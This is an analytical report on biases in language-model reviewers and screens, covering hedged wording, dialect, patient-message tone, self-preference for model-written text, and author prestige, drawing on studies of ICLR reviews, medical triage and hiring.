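The confident and hedged versions differed in both hedges and boosters, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited them again, changing mainly one kind of word at a time, and had three of the models review the results. Raising the number of hedges in the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words lowered the ratings from all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the version without the extra hedges higher for 39% of papers and the version with them higher for only 6%. Removing boosters had a clear effect only on that model's ratings, and the effect was smaller than that of adding hedges. But adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the ratings from all three models.

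That last result is odd if boosters signal confidence. Perhaps a text that uses "clearly" and "may" in quick succession seems inconsistent. Or the models may have penalised clumsy sentences, since these edits came from word lists and fixed rules. Clumsiness may then also explain part of the penalty for the inserted hedges. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5 wrote the main hedged versions in fluent prose and they lost too.

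The evidence that models penalize heavy hedging is much stronger than the evidence that they reward extra confidence. All six models rated the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions above the originals, by about a tenth of a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the originals to either version. The rewriting instructions called for removing mentions of appendices, which may have made the rewritten papers look less thorough.

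### Good agreement with experts can hide the bias

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident wording, and it also agreed most closely with human reviewers. For each original paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and measured how close that person's score came to the average of the others, then did the same for three of the models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the human reviewers scored 0.835 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882.

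These findings are compatible. A match of 0.882 means the model was typically off by about 12% of the scale, or roughly one point out of ten. Its average ratings of the confident and hedged versions differed by only 0.4 points, a bias small enough to be easily hidden by ordinary disagreements. The researchers also measured agreement on the original papers, which contain few hedges, so the bias had little chance to show.

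The measure also somewhat favors models, because a judge who gives every paper a middling score is never far from the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were less impressive at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Given one of each at random, it would rate the accepted paper higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its model matches experts better than they match one another, even if the model marks down cautious authors.

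### Does a hedge carry real information?

A scientist who writes "may" often has weaker evidence than one who writes "shows", so a reviewer who can't repeat the experiment has reason to consider the wording. On this view, the models were right to give the hedged papers less credit, because those papers claimed less.

The study partly supports this view. The hedged versions had the lowest AlignScore, which was still only 0.935 when the researchers deleted hedges and boosters before comparing. In one published example, a sentence saying that the researchers "evaluate" something was changed to say that they "attempt to assess" it, which is a weaker claim. Thirteen hedges per 1,000 words is also about one every three sentences, and a human reader might well wonder why an author was so unsure.

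But a hedge is most useful as a clue when the reader can't see the evidence, and the hedged papers had the same numbers and tables as the confident ones. All six models also penalised hedging in the 252 papers that ICLR had accepted, three of them more often than in the rejected papers and three less often. An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found a similar penalty when models judged answers to questions. Expressions of uncertainty affected the verdicts of every model tested, including GPT-4o, independently of whether the answers were correct. This makes it hard to explain the penalty entirely as a sensible reading of the author's doubts.

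Even an informative hedge should have a limited effect on what people get to read. Suppose that 10% of the fault reports a company receives are serious, and that half of the serious reports contain hedged wording, compared with three-quarters of the others. The chance that a hedged report is serious is then

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.75) = 7%.

The same calculation gives 18% for a report without hedges, so in this example a hedged report is less than half as likely to be serious. But if missing a serious report is 19 times as bad as reading a trivial one, someone should read every report with more than a 5% chance of being serious, including the hedged ones.

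The company could get the right figures only from its own records of how hedged and unhedged reports turned out. A general-purpose model doesn't have those records, so any penalty it applies to hedges is the right size only by chance.

### Rewriting papers to suit the reviewer

If wording affects scores, authors have a reason to write for the model that screens their work. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments. Ratings from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and every reviewing model raised its ratings of more papers than it lowered. OpenAI's models tended to raise their ratings more than Anthropic's, perhaps because OpenAI models had done the rewriting and models may prefer text like their own.

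This is weaker evidence of style bias than the 504-paper study, because the rewriting changed more than style. Some of the new versions contained interpretations that the experiments didn't support. They also had more hedges and more emphatic words, so hedges don't lower a rating in every setting, though other changes may have outweighed them.

Clearer writing sometimes makes a paper better, but a screen that gives extra credit for unsupported interpretations has failed at its main job. Wide use of such rewriting would also make papers more alike. The average similarity between two different papers, measured from their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

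Baumann and colleagues also found that model reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by models. The gap was wider for reviews of different papers, where the human average was 0.470 and GPT-5.1's was 0.646. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. In a small sample, the models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.49, and the human reviewers' ratings at 0.14.

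Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that part of this similarity comes from their design, because the simulated reviews came from two models with one fixed set of instructions. Among 75,800 real ICLR reviews, where people presumably used many models and instructions, those a detector labelled fully AI-generated were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.486 against 0.467). Reviews with similar wording may also differ in judgement.

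The strongest objection is that human review is also unreliable. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues answer that people's errors differ and partly cancel when several reviewers read a paper, while models trained on similar data repeat one another's errors. This is a good answer where an institution would otherwise use several readers, but a weaker one where a single clerk reads everything, because that clerk's tastes also affect every submission. The earlier estimate that a funder loses only five percentage points of its best proposals to a screen assumes independent errors, and a shared penalty for cautious wording would make that assumption false.

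### Second-language English and dialect

Whether the wording sounded native made little difference in the ICLR study. Five of the six models preferred the native version slightly more often, by ratios of at most 1.3, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four models gave the native versions somewhat better marks for clarity, which is reasonable, but this didn't carry over to the overall rating. When the researchers varied confidence and nativeness together, all six models rated confident non-native papers above hedged native ones more often than the reverse, though for two models the difference could be chance.

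When the researchers told the models to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native versions by 6.8 to 1. So the models could tell the versions apart but mostly ignored the difference under normal instructions.

That is reassuring for researchers who write good English as a second language, but much less so for other people, because the non-native versions were grammatical and ready for publication. They had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but none of the spelling mistakes or odd word order that may be common in a complaint from someone who learned English recently.

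Essay scoring comes closer to that case. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 27B, trained further on scored essays, on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. Human examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian first languages.

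This may be bias, or the model may have responded to a real difference in the quality of the English, because the bands are wide. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5 on a 5-point scale, and the corpus doesn't include the examiners' exact scores. Examiners put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so the German speakers in the medium band probably wrote somewhat better English too. A screen for complaints shouldn't reward better English even if the difference is real, because it isn't meant to grade the complainant's English.

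*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on an existing set of 2,019 tweets in African American English, which paid annotators had rewritten in standard American English with the same meaning. The models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when a model saw both versions together. Further training reduced the gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but did not do so consistently when it saw both versions.

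Screens that compare submissions two at a time, like those Oak Ridge and Stanford Impact Labs tested, may therefore have more dialect bias than screens that score each submission separately. The difference could be smaller in practice, because real submissions also differ in content, which gives the model another basis for comparing them.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative descriptions than standard English with the same meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a general preference for standard English, even when the user writes in African American English. These studies measure associations and preferences, so they don't show how many complaints a screen would lose. Content filters are more similar to such a screen because they control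 what other people see. According to the review of earlier research in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), automatic detectors of harmful content flag African American English disproportionately often.

### Patients' messages with typing errors and dramatic language

Medical triage is probably the closest tested equivalent of a complaints screen, because ordinary people write the messages and the model decides how much attention each one needs. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't affect treatment and checked whether the advice changed. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, on questions attached to 61 summaries of cancer patients and on 147 health questions from Reddit.

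A model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes that appeared when they reran the original message. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the question of whether the patient should manage at home without seeing anyone. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
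|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9* | 6.5* | 5.9* |
| Uncertain language | 9.8* | 3.0* | 2.3* |
| Typing errors | 7.0* | 1.0 | 1.8* |
| Extra blank space | 6.4* | 3.6* | 3.1* |
| All lower case | 6.0* | 5.2* | 4.6* |

Dramatic language did the most harm. A patient who writes "wow, it really, really hurts" presumably hopes to be taken more seriously, but the models more often told such patients to stay at home. Blank space and lower-case letters also had an effect, even though they can't change the meaning. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the models made fewer errors in the other direction, so an institution that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. After the researchers added blank space, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

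A small Llama model wrote the uncertain and colourful versions and may have altered some medical content. The models tested are also old now. Two later studies partly addressed these problems by asking people the same questions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that changes of tone affected models' decisions more than medical students'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and ten physicians with subtler rewording. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

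The comparison includes only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, which makes physicians look consistent. It still shows that the models changed their answers when most physicians saw no reason to. These averages also include changes to the patient's gender, but uncertain wording alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit from 96.0% to 86.6%.

The models in the 2026 study erred in a different direction. They mostly recommended too much care, and rewording often made that worse. A fixed bonus for hesitant or emotional messages therefore can't correct for style bias, because such messages may go unread in one system but may fill the urgent queue in another and delay other people's messages.

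### Human readers have style bias too

People also judge writing by its style, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues review several studies of this in human reviewers. In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, reviewers gave lower ratings to abstracts in non-native-like English than to the same content in native-like English, though the researchers called the evidence preliminary. After adjusting for other differences, Saposnik and colleagues still found that the journal *Stroke* accepted fewer submissions from countries where English isn't the main language. Sayegh and colleagues found a modest link between writing style and reviewers' recommendations in a simulated review.

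A model may be fairer than a human reviewer to non-native English writing. In the ICLR study, the model rated native and non-native writing about equally, whereas limited evidence suggests that human reviewers penalize non-native writing. Models and humans can't be compared in the same way on confidence, because the human studies didn't give reviewers the hedged and confident versions of those 504 papers. Human reviewers might prefer confident papers just as strongly.

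Tone also affected physicians. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, individual physicians gave the expected answer about tests and referrals in 92% of the original cases and 85% of the colourful ones. The two groups didn't contain the same cases, so the true effect of tone could be smaller.

### A hesitant witness and a worried employee

The results for research papers carry over only partly to witness reports. A reviewer can check a hedged sentence in a paper against a table, but a witness's words may be the only evidence. A model therefore has more reason to take a witness's hedges into account, but a mistaken reading also does more damage.

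People hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how people express uncertainty, notes that they hedge out of politeness, and more often with someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious. All of these apply to an employee who reports a manager's safety violation. "I might be wrong, but I think someone switched off the alarm" could come from a person who watched it happen and is afraid of losing their job. If a screen treats such hedges as doubt, it will tend to hold back reports about powerful people and serious matters.

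Some hedges are a sign of good evidence. A careful witness might write, "I saw the nurse change the setting, but I don't know what it was before." Another witness, who saw less, might confidently state that the nurse doubled the dose. An investigator would usually trust the first account more. Confident falsehoods can also mislead a model directly. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate on medical questions when the text included someone else's opinion in assertive language.

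A person who reads a hesitant report can call the employee who wrote it and ask what they saw, but a screen that holds the report back removes that chance. The employee could first have a chatbot make the report sound more confident, which might raise its score. But rewriting can add claims that the evidence doesn't support, as it did in some of the ICLR papers, and the employee would then have to defend claims about things they never saw.

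## Do models favour text written by models?

Language models may give higher scores to text written by language models, a tendency called self-preference. An employee who asks a chatbot to rewrite a hesitant report might therefore benefit even if the new version is no more confident. However, the term "self-preference" covers three different claims.

| Claim | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| A model prefers its own text | GPT-4 rates GPT-4's text higher than other models rate it |
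| A model prefers any model's text | Every model rates GPT-4's text higher than people do |
| Model-written text is simply better | People also rate GPT-4's text higher than human writing |

Here, a model "favours" a text if it picks that text more often or gives it a higher score; the word implies nothing more. If a model favours its own text, applicants gain by guessing which model the funder uses and writing with it. If it favours any model's text, everyone who uses a chatbot has an advantage over people who write unaided. If model-written text is better, a high score for it may not be bias. More than one of these can be true.

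### Recognition or predictability

Two papers from 2024 proposed the main explanations. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those by people and by the other models. All three favoured their own, most strongly when comparing them with human summaries. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, which suggested that a model might prefer its own text because it recognises it.

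Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognition, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model trained to pick its own summary from a pair may keep picking it when asked which is better.

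They also told the models who had written each summary, and sometimes swapped the labels. When the labels were swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2. Submissions don't normally carry such labels, so this result matters less for screening models.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models prefer text they find easy to predict. A language model gives each successive word a probability, and perplexity measures how surprising the whole text is to it:

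Perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. More predictable text has lower perplexity.

Wataoka and colleagues used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Four of the six older open-weight models they analysed favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the answer was their own. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so it would favour that text even without recognising it. Text from another model with similar training is probably quite predictable too, so the model would also favour other models' writing. The researchers suggest that text a model finds hard to predict (high-perplexity text)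 may come from subjects it doesn't fully understand, so a proposal in a new field could lose points whoever wrote it.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in their study, but they couldn't obtain its perplexity values, so they didn't test the explanation on the most biased model. Their measure also makes GPT-4 look more biased than it was overall. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when people preferred the other answer, and the reported bias is the difference, 0.52. Yet people chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and GPT-4 chose it in 90%. A judge that favoured the usual winner when unsure could produce a similar gap.

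### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, compared models with people more directly. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own descriptions of each. The same models then compared the human-written and model-written descriptions of an item, in both orders, and recommended one. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made similar choices without knowing who had written which text. The table shows what percentage of each group's choices were for the model-written version.

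| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The product results are the clearest, because people preferred the human descriptions and models strongly preferred GPT-4's. With abstracts, people liked GPT-4's version too, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. For this reason, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) called the evidence of discrimination for papers "inconclusive" in *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study. The 2025 version treats the remaining gap of 17 percentage points as a sign of bias, but six human judges are too few to measure such a gap precisely. Grant proposals are more like abstracts than like product listings, so this smaller, less certain gap is more relevant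 to funders.

These percentages also overstate how often a model would favour model-written text in a real screen. When two texts describe the same item, a slight preference for one style can decide nearly every choice. Real submissions differ in content, so a model-written proposal wouldn't necessarily beat a human-written one 78% of the time.

The five models acted as both writers and judges, so the same data can show whether each one favoured its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results in a grid of writers and judges and fitted this equation:

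yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human version, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ is how much judges overall favour writer i's text, bⱼ is how much judge j favours model-written text in general, and eᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. The term γ applies only when writer and judge are the same model. In a complete grid, γ equals the average for models judging their own text minus the average for all other combinations.

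For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' text over it 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the premium for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. But all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin estimates that the test would have detected a five-point premium for a model's own text 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely for these five models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on its business, but the underlying data are public.

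Other experiments do find that sharing an origin with a text affects how a model judges it. Żatuchin's literature review describes a study in which Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models (a family is a set of related models from one developer). Models favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although none judged its own output. In another study, Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers. Eight models favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. An applicant who used the funder's model might therefore gain a little, gain nothing or lose.

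### Résumés written by the employer's model

The strongest reported effects come from hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

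The researchers measured bias as the probability that a model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, they found a bias of 67% to 82% for the five larger models. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so a bias of 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time.

This looks mostly like a preference for model-written text in general. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own, and after the researchers accounted for human judgements of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

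Some of the advantage over human writing may have come from better content. The models were given the whole résumé when they wrote their summaries, but the judging model was given only the two summaries. If an applicant mentioned a qualification only further down the résumé, a model could add it to the summary and get a better rating. A screening model that reads the whole résumé would find the qualification in either version.

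Xu and colleagues partly answer this objection. In a second experiment, the models only edited the applicants' own summaries, and most still preferred the edited version, though generally less strongly. The researchers also had people compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own versions even where people thought the human-written one was better. But only three people judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each.

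The researchers then simulated shortlisting with pools of five candidates. Each candidate had one human-written and one model-written résumé, and all ten résumés competed for four interviews. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If 60% is a ratio, model-written résumés took about 2.5 of the four places. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, which would mean a greater imbalance. The simulation is more realistic than a choice between two summaries because the candidates differ. However, every human-written résumé still had a model-written version in the same pool, which wouldn't happen in practice.

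Two simple remedies reduced the bias. Telling the judging model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote with two much smaller models cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%, but random votes alone would produce much of this second reduction. If a model chooses its own text with probability p and two coin tosses supply the other votes, the majority chooses that text with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. This halves the bias, from 82% to 41%, but it would also halve the model's preference for a better candidate. An employer would need to check that the vote still identifies good applicants.

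### Favouritism or weaker papers?

In real submissions, people who use a model may also do different work from people who don't. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and called a text model-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

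At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, model-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human-written reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for model-assisted papers. A simple invented example shows how a gap like the extra 0.38 points can arise even if models don't favour model-assisted papers.

| Average rating | Human-written reviews | Model-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
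| Any weak paper | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Any strong paper | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Human-written papers (20% weak) | 5.4 | 5.6 | +0.2 |
| Model-assisted papers (70% weak) | 3.9 | 4.6 | +0.7 |

In this example, model-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not a model helped write them. The reviews treat papers of the same quality alike, but model-assisted papers seem to gain an extra half point only because more of them are weak.

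Sharma and colleagues found both parts of this pattern in the real data. They used one human review of each paper to estimate its quality, then compared the other reviews. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. Model-assisted reviews added 0.4 to 0.5 points to the scores of the weakest group, but almost nothing to those of good papers.

But leniency towards weak papers can't explain the whole 0.38. About 52% of the model-assisted papers in this analysis were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. Extra leniency of 0.45 points would create an apparent preference of only (0.52 − 0.28) × 0.45 = 0.11 points.

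Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper. In that comparison, model-assisted reviews gave model-assisted papers scores 0.34 points higher than other reviews did, and human-written papers scores 0.24 points higher. So most of the original gap probably arose because the two kinds of reviews covered different papers. The remaining 0.10-point gap could be due to chance, and is about the size that leniency towards weak papers would produce.

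This is good evidence against strong favouritism at these conferences, but it doesn't rule out a weaker kind. One of the analyses still found a preference of about 0.5 points among papers of middling quality. The preference wasn't significant when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, but that test included only 131 model-assisted papers from this group. The measure of quality is itself a human rating, so if some reviewers mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot, the paper will count as weak and reviewers who don't mind the prose will appear lenient.

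Errors in detecting AI text may also hide favouritism, because they leave a mix of human-written and model-written texts in each group. Detectors can disagree widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own method with EditLens, a detector from the company Pangram, on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, compared with 5% for *Sem-Detect*'s method.

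A person usually chose the rating in a model-assisted review, but nobody corrects an automatic screen. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers without human help. Its ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for model-assisted papers and 1.62 for human-written papers. This difference may not reflect favouritism, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Its ratings would therefore exceed the human ones most for the papers that humans rated lowest. Among accepted papers, the difference between the two gaps vanished.

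Such a judge is a poor screen even if it favours nobody. Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI reviews of the same ICLR 2026 papers matched the conference's decisions. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71% of the time. Some of the gap may be because the decision-makers gave AI reviews less weight.

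### What the Pangram data show

Pangram also ran its detectors on all the ICLR 2026 papers and reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that papers with more AI-generated text received lower average scores, and calls this the opposite of earlier findings that models prefer their own output. Emi also found that AI-generated reviews gave higher scores, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones.

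Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* says that AI reviews graded AI papers more harshly. Emi doesn't say this, but describes how scores varied with the amount of AI text in papers and, separately, in reviews. About four-fifths of the reviews weren't fully AI-generated, so the lower scores for AI-written papers may mostly reflect human opinions.

Model-assisted reviews could favour model-assisted papers even if they scored them lower than human-written papers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, model-assisted reviews rated model-assisted papers 0.59 points below human-written papers, but human-written reviews rated them 0.97 points below. Only the difference between these two gaps is evidence about favouritism, and it too can be misleading when the papers differ in quality.

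### Which tests could settle the question

A better test would give a person and several models the same facts and have each write a submission. All the models would then score every version, as would experts who didn't know who or what had written each one. If a model rated its own version higher than the other models did, it would be favouring its own text. If all the models rated model-written versions higher than the experts did, they would share a bias towards such text.

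Adding models improves a test's chance of detecting favouritism more than adding comparisons does. Żatuchin calculates that a test with five models and 200 comparisons per combination would detect a five-point advantage for a model's own text 66% of the time. Raising the number of comparisons to 3,000 would increase this to 85%, while using ten models and keeping 200 comparisons per combination would increase it to 92%.

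Human judges are necessary because model judges can't reveal a bias that all the models share. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, uses three other models as "gold" judges to measure how much a model overrates its own answers, so it can only detect a model that favours those answers more than the other models do. People and models can disagree about the same papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), human checkers looked at pairs in which model reviewers had favoured the model-written paper, and more often chose the human-written one.

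Reviewers who choose to use a model may also differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment would solve. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, so experiments on this scale are possible. But randomly assigning reviewers doesn't make human-written and model-written papers equally good, so a test of favouritism would still need matched versions of the same work. The versions should also compete with ordinary submissions, because a funder needs to know how many of them would pass its threshold.

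The evidence so far is much stronger that models share a preference for model-written text than that each model generally prefers its own. Even the shared preference is uncertain in newer models. In Baumann and colleagues' study, papers got higher ratings after a language model rewrote them, but most of the models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, including one from the Claude family, didn't rate Claude's confident rewrites above the originals.

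### When everyone uses a model

Applicants who think model-written text passes more often have a reason to use a model, even if they are wrong. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the price people must pay for a good model if they want fair treatment. People who can't afford one, or don't want to use one, are at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could entrench the style of whichever model dominates. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring, so applicants may benefit from such tools even if models don't favour their own writing.

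As more people use models, readers can infer less about a person from good writing. Suppose an employer reads cover letters from applicants, 20% of whom are strong. Without a model, 80% of the strong applicants and 30% of the others write a polished letter, and the rest write rough ones. Now suppose the same proportion of rough writers in each group begins to use a model that always produces a polished letter.

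| Rough writers who use a model | Share of letters that are polished | Chance that a polished letter comes from a strong applicant | Chance that a rough letter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| Half | 70% | 26% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 94% | 21% | 7% |

At first, a polished letter raises the chance that the applicant is strong from 20% to 40%. Once nine in ten rough writers use a model, it barely raises that chance above 20%. A rough letter is as bad a sign as before, because strong and weak applicants adopt the model at the same rate. If strong applicants were more likely to avoid models, perhaps because they object to them, a rough letter would be a less reliable sign of a weak applicant.

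Reviews may have lost a similar signal. Emi argues that a long review used to suggest careful thought, but that AI-generated reviews are long and often say little. The evidence on papers is less clear. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) used 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026 to compare how reviewers' separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution related to overall ratings and to acceptance. Submissions grew from 7,404 to 19,814 over that period. Between 2024 and 2025, the results for ratings and acceptance moved in opposite directions, so they don't show whether the balance between substance and presentation has changed.

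Losing this signal isn't always bad. Fluent English was an unfair test of researchers with good ideas who wrote in a second language, and it should never have mattered in a complaint. The loss is greater where careful writing showed that an applicant had spent time on the application or could do the job.

A threshold that a funder set from past decisions may also become outdated. If the earlier scores partly reflected polish, widespread use of models will raise scores without improving the proposals, so the same score will correspond to a lower chance of success. The funder would have to reset the threshold using recent submissions, including some from people who still write without a model.

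## Who is speaking, and what they object to

Apart from how people write, a screen may also respond to their name, employer or rank, or to the fact that they are criticising something. Both matter a great deal outside science, because most complaints carry a name and nearly all criticise somebody.

### The same paper from a different university

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. They gave each paper one invented author and made a version for each of 16 universities, eight highly ranked, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight lower-ranked, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State. The models rated every version from 1 to 10. The table shows results for five of the models on the accepted papers, as percentages of all comparisons between a version from a highly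 ranked university and one from a lower-ranked university.

| Model | High-ranked version rated higher | Low-ranked version rated higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | 67.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | 78.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 |

All nine models leaned towards the high-ranked universities, for accepted and rejected papers alike.

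For the models that allowed it, the researchers also looked behind the stated rating. Before a model outputs a number, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and the "soft rating" is the average weighted by those probabilities:

Soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

A model might give a rating of 6 a 60% probability and a rating of 5 a 40% probability for one version of a paper, and 55% and 45% for the other. It would state a 6 both times, but its soft ratings, the probability-weighted averages, would be 5.60 and 5.55. By soft rating, Ministral 8B rated the high-ranked version higher in 68.6% of comparisons and the low-ranked version higher in 26.6%.

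Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the stated ratings mask a much stronger hidden bias, which somewhat overstates their result. Ministral's stated ratings favoured the high-ranked universities by 2.9 to 1 and its soft ratings by 2.6 to 1, so the soft ratings were no more lopsided. Most of the ties in the stated ratings became differences in the soft ratings, some of which may be as small as a hundredth of a point. Even differences that small can affect rankings. A screen that averages several runs, as in the UKRI study, produces something close to a soft rating, and a funder that ranks proposals by it will put one applicant above another for a hundredth of a point.

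The university also changed some decisions. The researchers set a threshold from each model's ratings of the papers with no author listed, then checked which papers crossed it. Gemini moved 17.5% of accepted papers below the threshold when the author was from a low-ranked university, compared with 10.3% when the author was from a high-ranked one. The gap was 4 to 7 percentage points for all four models in this part of the study.

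An author's rank and publication record had effects at least as large. Several models rated 25% to 45% of accepted papers higher when the author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate. An author with 100 publications at leading venues got a higher rating than an author with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Gender had smaller effects, which favoured men in some models and women in others.

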